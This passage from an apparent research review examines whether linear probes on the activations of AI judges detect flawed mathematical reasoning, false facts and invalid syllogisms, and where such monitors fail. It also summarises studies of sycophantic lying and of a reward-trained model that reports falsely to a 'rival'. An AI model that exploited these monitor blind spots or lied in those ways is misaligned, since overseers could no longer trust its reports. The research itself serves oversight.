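To look inside the judges, Sun and colleagues turned to four open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3, which now gave a simple verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the solution, before the judge began its evaluation, and sorted the solutions into three groups:

- sound solutions that the judge accepted
- flawed solutions that it rejected
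- flawed solutions that it wrongly accepted

A first linear probe was trained on solutions the grader had judged correctly, both sound ones it accepted and flawed ones it rejected. The probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions from these two groups at layer 18 of GPT-oss-20B, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions the grader had accepted.

This result alone doesn't show that the activations contain information about the judge's mistake. The judge was right about every training solution, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict rather than whether the solution is correct. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, also trained a probe on programs that a judge had assessed correctly, with the stated aim of learning which verdict the activations encode. When Sun and colleagues retrained their probe on random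 labels, its accuracy dropped to chance, but the same would happen with a probe that copies the verdict.

The groups also contain different mixes of flaws. From GPT-oss-20B's detection rates, I estimate that circular solutions make up roughly 42% of the rejected group but only 4% of the wrongly accepted group, where nearly half the solutions are shuffled. That difference alone would make a probe fail on the wrongly accepted solutions if it had mainly learned to recognize circular prose.

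The second probe is stronger evidence because Sun and colleagues trained it on all three groups, which included labelled examples of the error it was supposed to catch. Copying the verdict no longer works, because the verdict is wrong on every wrongly accepted solution. If some direction in the activations had cleanly separated these solutions from sound ones, training should have found it. Yet in GPT-oss-20B, accuracy on the wrongly accepted solutions stayed near 50%. Results for the Qwen models varied, though accuracy was generally lower on wrongly accepted solutions than on rejected ones.

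However, a probe with 50% accuracy on wrongly accepted solutions may still be better than chance. All of these solutions are flawed, so 50% accuracy means that the probe flags half of them. It would do no better than chance if it also flagged half of the sound solutions, but it would be a weak but useful detector if it flagged only 15% of them.

The average also hides large differences between flaws. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions caught by the verdict and by a probe trained on all three groups.

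| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B verdict | GPT-oss-20B probe | Qwen3-4B verdict | Qwen3-4B probe | Qwen3-235B verdict | Qwen3-235B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing premises | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 | 84.0 | 17.2 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 | 56.9 | 13.7 | 65.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

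GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8 of every 100 shuffled solutions, while the probe caught 84.0. Even if the probe caught everything the judge rejected, it must also have caught 61.2 of the 77.2 that the judge wrongly accepted, so it caught at least 79% of the judge's mistakes. For missing premises, the same calculation gives no evidence that the probe caught any of the judge's mistakes. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the judges register shuffled steps internally but fail to detect missing premises even internally. The evidence for a shared error therefore comes mainly from missing premises, and partly from missing steps.

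Even the probe's success on shuffled steps may come from simply checking whether the last step produces the stated answer. A random shuffle of a five-step solution leaves the final calculation in last place only one time in five, so this check would catch about 80% of such shuffles without judging the logic. The probe reads the activations at the end of the solution, where this clue is easy to find, and Sun and colleagues did not compare the probe with a text-only rule.

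### Readings during the chain of thought

The researchers also trained probes on the judges' activations at ten points in the chain of thought, again leaving out the wrongly accepted solutions. In GPT-oss-20B, the probes' estimated probability that a solution was sound stayed near 1 for accepted sound solutions and near 0 for rejected flawed ones. For wrongly accepted solutions, it began at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

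Sun and colleagues interpret the rise as a right answer gradually overriding the judge's representation of the reasoning. But these probes, like the first one, may be detecting the verdict. If so, the rise only shows the judge settling on a decision, and any solution it accepts would end with a high reading.

The early reading could still be useful as a warning. Campos and colleagues estimate whether a verdict is right from how far a probe's probability lies from 0.5, so a solution with a reading of 0.5 would need further checks. For one of their two models, such a score beat the judge's own confidence by 0.11 in AUC, and by 0.09 on new programming languages. However, none of their methods for predicting whether a verdict is right transferred reliably to a new benchmark, and nobody has tested such a warning on the flawed mathematics. An average of 0.5 could also come from a mixture of readings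 near 0 and near 1, and then the warning would miss many of the errors.

### Changing the answer

Patching tests whether the right answer causes the acceptance. Sun and colleagues took solutions that the judge had wrongly accepted, raised each whole-number answer by one, and stored the activations at the answer's tokens. They then inserted these activations into a run on the original solution and let the judge continue. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed from correct to incorrect.

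| Judge | Answer changed in the text | Activations patched at all layers | Activations patched at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8 | 55.6 | 14.2 (layer 16) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 47.2 (layer 15) |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 52.2 | 27.6 (layer 19) |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3 | 85.6 | 44.1 (layer 72) |

In the Qwen models, patching all layers worked about as well as changing the text, and in GPT-oss-20B it worked somewhat less well. Patching only the layer where the probes were most accurate had a smaller but real effect. The rates did not differ significantly between kinds of flaw. The answer is therefore a cause of the verdict in many of these cases.

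The patch makes the answer wrong, which gives the judge a new and legitimate reason to reject the solution, so a rejection doesn't show that the judge noticed the bad reasoning. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B rejected a patched circular solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and its quoted reasoning never mentions the circularity. Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, so right answers can't fully explain why it accepts flawed solutions. Deleting the answer would be a cleaner test than changing it, because the judge would then have only the reasoning to assess.

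### Statistics that cannot be right

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found another missing signal when models weigh conflicting sources. They showed models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a single estimate. One analyst sometimes supported a figure with impossible statistics. In one example, the analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The correct interval for a sample of that size is about 73.3% to 76.7%, more than 50 times as wide.

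When six models reviewed this claim on its own, each identified the problem at least 95% of the time. They were much worse at spotting an impossible p-value in a marketing claim (0–23%), and they found something to criticize in every valid claim as well. In the discussion, the ability to spot the impossible interval had little effect. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

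so 0 means that the model follows the others and 1 that it follows the analyst. In one discussion the others averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious in its reasoning, then estimated 52–55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. Across all discussions in which the analyst stood alone, Claude Opus 4.5 gave impossible statistics an influence of 0.67 and valid ones 0.68.

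For two 32-billion-parameter models, the researchers then trained linear probes on claims from one subject (customer retention, marketing or public health) and tested them on claims from another. The table gives the average AUCs for claims inside the discussion.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable methods from unsuitable ones | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Statistics present from statistics absent | 0.63 | 0.85 |
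| Valid statistics from impossible ones | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The activations encode that a claim comes with numbers, but show no general sign of whether the numbers are possible. The AUC for validity did not exceed 0.60 at any of the 64 layers, and a small nonlinear network did no better (0.53 and 0.55). Within the customer retention discussions alone, a probe on OLMo reached 0.995, but the impossible version of the retention claim also included an extra p-value, which may be all the probe detected.

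For claims shown alone, Pradhan and Goley report much better averages of 0.87 and 0.88, but their scoring counts a probe that is consistently wrong as a success. A probe trained on public health claims had an AUC of 0 on customer retention, which means it ranked every pair backwards. If backwards rankings counted as errors, the averages would be about 0.40 and 0.46. The models encode a difference between these claims when each is shown alone, but an overseer would need labels from each new subject to know which way to read the probe's scores.

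### When the probe shares the error

If the activations of wrongly accepted solutions lie among those of the sound ones, no linear probe can separate them, and moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. An overseer who used such a probe as a second opinion could be worse off, because the probe's agreement with the verdict would look like confirmation. The signal would be missing, as it was for the mazes in "A verifier that answers yes to every question", but here the judge can solve the underlying problem.

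The easiest training labels to collect in mathematics would not help either. They are based only on whether the final answer is right, so they would mark every flawed solution in this dataset as correct. A probe trained on such labels can also miss errors when the final answer is wrong. Subhnil and colleagues trained one for an 8-billion-parameter model and examined failed attempts in which one step had ruined a solution that could have succeeded until then. The probe rated 81% of these attempts as more likely right than wrong.

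When the correctness signal is missing, the judge has to compute something different. Pradhan and Goley tried a checklist that told models which statistical problems to look for. For GPT 5.4, it reduced the influence of impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26 and that of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. The researchers stress that no model came to distrust only the impossible statistics, but in their figures the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. Writing such a checklist requires knowing the likely flaws in advance, and an overseer often won't know them.

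### Other layers, tokens and probes

A useful signal may also exist in parts of a model that the probes did not cover. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models solutions to simple addition problems. All four could compute the right sums, but they had great difficulty detecting an error when the solution repeated the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16" followed by a conclusion of 16 apples. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the attention heads responsible for the verdict mainly checked in the middle layers whether the two numbers matched. A linear probe could read the correct sum only in later layers. Adding activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised accuracy on these errors by about 81 points. The model therefore had the information needed to catch the error, but only in layers after the check.

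One failed probe is weak evidence that the activations contain nothing useful. Sun and colleagues tested linear probes at the end of the solution and at points in the judge's reasoning, so they could have missed a signal at the flawed step itself or one that only a nonlinear probe can read. A probe's results also depend on how it is trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations with different labels and procedures, and the probes ranked two kinds of failed solution in opposite orders.

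In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built a probe from a small transformer that reads the activations from every layer at every token of a reasoning step. It detected Qwen3-8B's wrong steps with an average precision-recall score of 0.604, compared with 0.565 for the best of eight much larger process reward models and 0.278 for guessing. But they did not test it specifically on bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. Qwen3-8B labelled the training data for one version of the probe and DeepSeek R1 for another. Both models saw the correct answer when judging the steps, which could introduce the same bias into the probe. In tests by Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 gave full marks to 46.3% of the flawed solutions with right answers.

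## Factual questions, common misconceptions and reworded statements

Short factual answers contain no reasoning to check, so they allow a direct test of whether a model's activations separate true from false better than its output does. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Confidence Manifold* using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions and come with correct and incorrect answers. They fed the answers to 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and trained a linear probe on the activations at each answer's last token. They tested the probe on questions that were not in the training set.

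The researchers compared the probe with scores computed from the model's output. P(True) is the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, they sampled five answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the groups. The table gives the AUCs, including those for Burns and colleagues' consistency method, which trains a probe without labels.

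| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Consistency method | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The supervised probes beat the best output score by 0.24 to 0.37, but this lead almost disappears on ordinary question sets. For Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues compared P(True) with a very simple method that checks whether an answer's activations are closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones.

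| Qwen2 7B | TruthfulQA | SciQ (science) | FEVER (checking claims) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Activations | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

P(True) for the same model on TruthfulQA is 0.64 in the first table and 0.48 in the second, so it depends a lot on the setup, but it is far behind in both.

The difference comes from misconceptions that the model rates as very likely true. A model learns from human writing, where a popular falsehood may appear more often than the fact. Suppose it gives "Sydney" a P(True) of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.6. No threshold accepts "Canberra" and rejects "Sydney", so the repair that worked for Qwen3-0.6B on logic problems can't help. Semantic entropy fails because it measures uncertainty, and a model that assigns a misconception high probability will repeat it in all five samples.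 Incorrect answers had a higher average entropy than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily.

The probe may still be detecting something narrower than truth, such as whether a claim sounds like one that people often debunk. Cho and colleagues showed that length alone scores only 0.54, and that a probe trained on the original answers scores 0.926 on paraphrases of answers to new questions. But the paraphrases only add an opening such as "To be precise" to the same answer. A classifier given only the text would be a better control, because it would show how well the wording alone predicts whether an answer is correct.

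The probes also scored answers taken from the dataset. When Qwen2 7B chose its own answers to CommonsenseQA, the AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.688. An AI judge usually reads another model's answers, which is closer to the setting with dataset answers, though another model's answers won't be as tidy.

Adding the probe's direction to the activations lowered Qwen2 7B's error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore influences answers, but steering along it corrects few errors.

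### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't state

Misconceptions are not the only case where activations do better. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had an AI judge label them all. They then measured

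K = (pairs where the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

K is the AUC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. The next table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
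| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. P(True) ranks five of them correctly, so K is 0.625, while the probe ranks all eight correctly. The probe would still be a poor yes-or-no judge here, because all its scores are below 0.5.

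Gekhman and colleagues express the gap as a share of the best output score:

relative gap = (K of the probe − K of the best output score) / (K of the best output score)

For the Volvo question, the gap is (1 − 0.625) / 0.625, or 60%. The gap averaged 40% over models and question types, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative increases in K, not percentage points of accuracy, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would also be a gap of 40%.

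The choice of wrong answers may explain why this result differs from the near-parity on ordinary question sets. Gekhman and colleagues used errors sampled from the model itself. TruthfulQA selects for falsehoods that people find plausible, and models learn to repeat these. Activations thus seem to help most when the wrong answer is one the model is likely to give. Part of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found may also arise because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations.

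The practical gain was smaller than the gap suggests, mainly because the models often never produced the correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable one gave 22.3%. Adding correct answers to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though none of the 1,000 samples contained it. A judge is better placed to benefit from this knowledge because another model proposes the answers.

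### Changes of wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation, negation, translation into French or Spanish, and Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). Because they trained new probes on the altered statements, a low score means the truth has become harder to read from the activations, not merely that an old probe failed on new text.

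They measured how unusual a statement is for a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Across ten models and four datasets, probes generally did worse as perplexity rose. With Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics, linear probes, small neural networks and P(True) all started at an AUC of at least 0.96. P(True) then declined fastest, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the linear probe. Odd wording is thus a problem for activations, but no reason to go back to the output.

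The exact slopes may be unreliable. For the same model and type of probe on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the paper gives −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. Some of the loss may also come from errors in the altered statements, since heavy typos may garble the name a fact depends on and machine translation makes mistakes. Measuring human accuracy on the altered statements would show how much of the loss these errors explain.

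Two changes did not follow the trend. Translation did more damage than the perplexity predicted. Negation did no damage, at least for the small neural networks, although earlier probes trained on plain statements had failed on negated ones. The activations still separated true negated statements from false ones, but the earlier probes had learned to read something else.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show where that failure arises. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind. But at layers 4 to 10 their AUC was about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that only detects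 whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements also worked on negated ones. Choosing a layer by its probe's accuracy on familiar kinds of statements can therefore select one where the probe fails on other kinds.

### New topics, harder tasks and other kinds of falsehood

Poulis and colleagues also made the task harder using the same facts. A typical statement is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. On lists of five, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59, so there was little for any linear probe to find in that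 case. The harder tasks also had longer statements, and the researchers could not rule out that length contributed to the results.

Asking in the prompt whether the statement is correct also affects how well probes transfer. With this instruction, probes trained on single-operation sums separated true from false simple facts perfectly. Probes trained on two operations had transferred weakly without it, but with it their average AUC on those facts was 0.96. This is encouraging for AI judges, whose prompts always ask for an assessment. However, probes trained without the instruction often did worse once the researchers added it, so a probe should be trained with the prompt it will be used with.

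Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth. Their statements concern definitions, empirical facts, logic, events in fiction and ethical behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The same probes reached only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

- In sycophantic lying, the model answers a question one way, then changes its answer to match a user who claims expertise and prefers another.
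- In the expectation-inverted test, the model has instructions to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

The second result is weak evidence about how well probes detect factual truth, because a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUC of 0 on such labels. The first result is more troubling for an overseer, who needs a probe most when something has swayed the model. Chat training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version.

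Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one, including both kinds of lying. A single direction can therefore fit all the domains. But since the training set included examples from each domain, this doesn't show that the probe would catch a new kind of falsehood, and the researchers warn that it might not.

They also found a measure that almost perfectly predicts how well a probe transfers (R² = 0.98). For a probe with weights w₁ trained elsewhere and a probe with weights w₂ trained on the target domain, it is

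similarity = w₁·Σw₂ / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

where Σ describes how the activations vary and covary in the target domain. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data, which makes its success less surprising, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe will also be good. It can't tell an overseer in advance whether a probe will work on an unlabelled domain, because w₂ requires labels from that domain.

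The measure helps explain a result from Cho and colleagues. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of questions with a passage and a true or made-up answer. These scores are odd because the probe directions for the two sets were almost at right angles (a cosine of 0.08), which might suggest scores near 0.5. If the activations vary mostly along a few directions, even a small component shared by the two probe directions can make the probes' scores strongly opposed.

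### Looking for truth without labels

Labels are hardest to obtain for questions that people can't answer, and these are the questions for which an overseer would most like to have a truth probe. The consistency method of Burns and colleagues needs none, because the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question can't both be true. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimizes the average of

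loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, because giving 0.5 to both versions would make the first term zero but add 0.25 to the loss. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

This formula has no term for truth, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that many other features satisfy it equally well. Suppose the prompt asks whether a film review is positive and adds that Alice thinks it is. A probe that detects agreement with Alice gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, so its loss is zero even if Alice is wrong. The same is true for any yes-or-no property of a question, because a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" version when the question has the property and to the "No" version when it doesn't.

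A linear probe can learn such a rule only if the activations contain a suitable direction. But the loss does not favor truth over other suitable directions, so the result depends on which feature is most prominent. In the experiments, inserting Alice's opinion made the method learn her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

Later work has not solved this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs into groups with similar activations and normalizes each group separately. This can remove a prominent distracting feature that differs between groups, but the next most prominent feature may not be truth either.

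Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods. They paired correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then randomly picked one solution from each pair and added a character's approval, added extra punctuation or changed the tense. Accuracy fell most for the most prominent of these features. On political claims, most methods recovered the speaker's leaning even when prompted to judge factual accuracy. Probes trained on easy labelled statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, had similar trouble. No method was reliable when most training examples were correct or when some questions had no right answer, and combining several methods helped only partly.

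The researchers gave the method an advantage in these tests by using the true labels to decide which end of an unsupervised direction meant "true". The method can still work well when truth is the main difference within each pair, as its scores of 0.80 and 0.85 on TruthfulQA suggest. But without labels, a user can't tell whether it has found truth or Alice's opinion. The unlabelled preference probes of Maiya and colleagues carry the same risk.

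### No general truth signal, or too narrow a sample

When a truth probe fails on new data, the model may have no general representation of truth, only separate signals for separate tasks. Or it may have a general representation that the probe missed because something else predicted the labels equally well in the probe's training data.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how completely a narrow sample can mislead. A system prompt sets a flag to 0 or 1, and a model trained by rewards learns to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials can't distinguish them. On rival trials they are opposites, and the probe's two AUCs must therefore add up to 1:

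AUC for the true value + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1

At the final layer of Gemma 2 9B, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be decoded from them. However, the flag appears openly in the prompt, and the probe may only be detecting a retained copy of it.

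The ally-trained probe has the same problem as any probe trained only on answers that a judge graded correctly, such as Sun and colleagues' first probe for flawed mathematics. Testing it on more examples of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. With one prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both scored perfectly on held-out ally trials. On rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

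To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs three probes, all tested on the same target data. The first is trained on one other dataset, the second on several other datasets, and the third on the target itself. The table arranges the published AUCs this way.

| Target | Model | Trained on one other set | Trained on several other sets | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA (average) | Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
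| The same three sets | Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same three sets | GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| HaluEval | Qwen2 7B | 0.24 | not reported | 0.98 |
| Counting among five cities | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | not reported | 0.82 |
| Sums with three operations | Llama 3.1 8B | below 0.65 | not reported | 0.59 (one prompt) |

If the probe trained on the target dataset fails, the signal is missing or not linear, as seems to be the case for the longer sums. If both that probe and one trained on several other datasets succeed, the model has a general signal and the single training dataset was too narrow, as with Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B. If only the probe trained on the target succeeds, as with GPT-2, the signals may be separate, or the other datasets may still have too much in common with each other. For HaluEval and the counting task, the result needed to tell these cases apart is missing.

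On short factual questions, a narrow sample is the better explanation for the larger models. This is less clear than it looks from the table, because Jayabahu's mixed probe had about twice as many examples as the ally-trained one and may have gained simply from that. A stricter test would give both probes the same number of labels. The small models in the comparison were also the only ones without instruction training, so the GPT-2 result can't be attributed to size alone.

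A probe that reads a general signal in one model also doesn't necessarily work on another. Probes transferred between Qwen2 7B and GPT-2 did no better than guessing (0.44 to 0.48). Similarly, preference probes transferred only weakly to unseen judges.

### What to hold out

A random split of one dataset tests very little. Someone who plans to rely on a truth probe should keep the following out of its training data:

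- **Whole questions**, together with every answer and rewording that belongs to them.
- **A dataset with a different format**, as well as different topics. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly, but there were only 12 facts per subject and all the responses had a similar structure, which may be all the probe learned.
- **Negated, translated and harder statements**, since a probe can be nearly perfect on simple ones and fail on all three.
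- **Cases where truth conflicts with its usual companions**, such as the judge's own verdict, the user's opinion or popular belief. The results for these cases should be reported separately.
- **Answers from the models that the judge will grade.** This matters even more for factuality probes used as rewards, because training changes the answers they have to assess.

Before the test, researchers have to fix the layer, the prompt and the cut-off, and decide which end of the scale means "true". Otherwise a probe that ranks false statements above true ones can count as a success, as in Pradhan and Goley's averages.

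The probe also needs to be compared with a classifier that uses only the words of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained such a classifier on plain and negated statements about cities and tested it on negated statements about Spanish-English translations. The classifier's accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for published probes, which is good evidence that those probes use more than surface wording. This check doesn't require access to the model.

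## Judging logical validity when the conclusion is believable

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a judge that recognizes true statements still has to check the logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In the studies below, a conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world. The table gives a syllogism (an argument with two premises and a conclusion) for each combination of validity and plausibility, taken from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025).

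| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

Belief bias, which psychologists first described in people, is the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, regardless of whether the arguments are valid. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which participants accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The paper also reports the same bias in the language models of the time.

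The best recent models show little belief bias on short syllogisms. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged 99.6% of 256 worded problems correctly. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did only 0.9 points worse when logic and belief conflicted than when they agreed.

Llama 3.2 3B was 46.9 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, but most of that gap probably comes from a tendency to answer "invalid". Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with made-up words such as "blargs" as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in which logic and belief agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 in which they conflict are valid. A model that answered "invalid" every time would therefore show a gap of 52 points, and Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments.

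### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a more balanced set. They filled all 64 combinations of premises with ten groups of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, to make 1,280 syllogisms, half with plausible conclusions. Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged each argument "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after written reasoning. The researchers measured

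content effect = ½ × [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

where A is the accuracy on each group. The result is the average amount by which a plausible conclusion raises the rate of "valid" verdicts. At 0 plausibility has no influence on average, and at 1 it decides every verdict. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B in percent.

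| Argument | Immediate verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 |

Without reasoning, the two differences are 1.000 − 0.609 = 0.391 and 0.980 − 0.675 = 0.305, and their average is 0.348. With reasoning, they are 0.056 and 0.134, and their average is 0.095 (the paper gives 0.096, a rounding difference). Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it.

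The content effect is only useful alongside accuracy, because a judge that calls every argument valid, like the verifier in "A verifier that answers yes to every question", has a content effect of 0.

No single threshold can correct Qwen2.5-32B's immediate verdicts, because the model accepts too many arguments with plausible conclusions and rejects too many with implausible ones. Moving the threshold improves the verdicts on one group and worsens them on the other. A separate threshold for each group might work, with the judge first classifying each conclusion as true or false. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report the logit margins needed to test this.

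### Directions for validity and plausibility

To see how the models represent the two properties, the researchers gave them a second task. The models judged 1,056 of the conclusions on their own as true or false. For each task and layer, the researchers then took the activations at the last token before the verdict and computed a difference in means:

v_validity = (average h when the model says "valid") − (average h when it says "invalid")

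v_plausibility = (average h when the model says "true") − (average h when it says "false")

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In the layers where steering worked well, the validity and plausibility directions of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B had average similarities of 0.53 to 0.64, though one passage of the paper gives the lower end as 0.48. At a similarity of 0.6, moving the activations 10 units along the plausibility direction also moves them 6 units along the validity direction. The validity direction had similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with directions for harmlessness and for whether one term is broader than another.

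The directions can also change verdicts. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the validity direction when the model had said "invalid" and subtracted it when the model had said "valid". In the later layers, this flipped nearly every verdict. They then steered validity verdicts with the plausibility direction, and plausibility verdicts with the validity direction. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped at most about half.

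None of this shows that the judge has a correct internal judgment when its verdict is wrong. The researchers built both directions from the model's own answers because they wanted to study what the model "believes". If the judge wrongly accepts the argument about roses, that argument's activations go into the "valid" average. The validity direction therefore reflects the difference between arguments the judge accepts and arguments it rejects, including those it misjudges.

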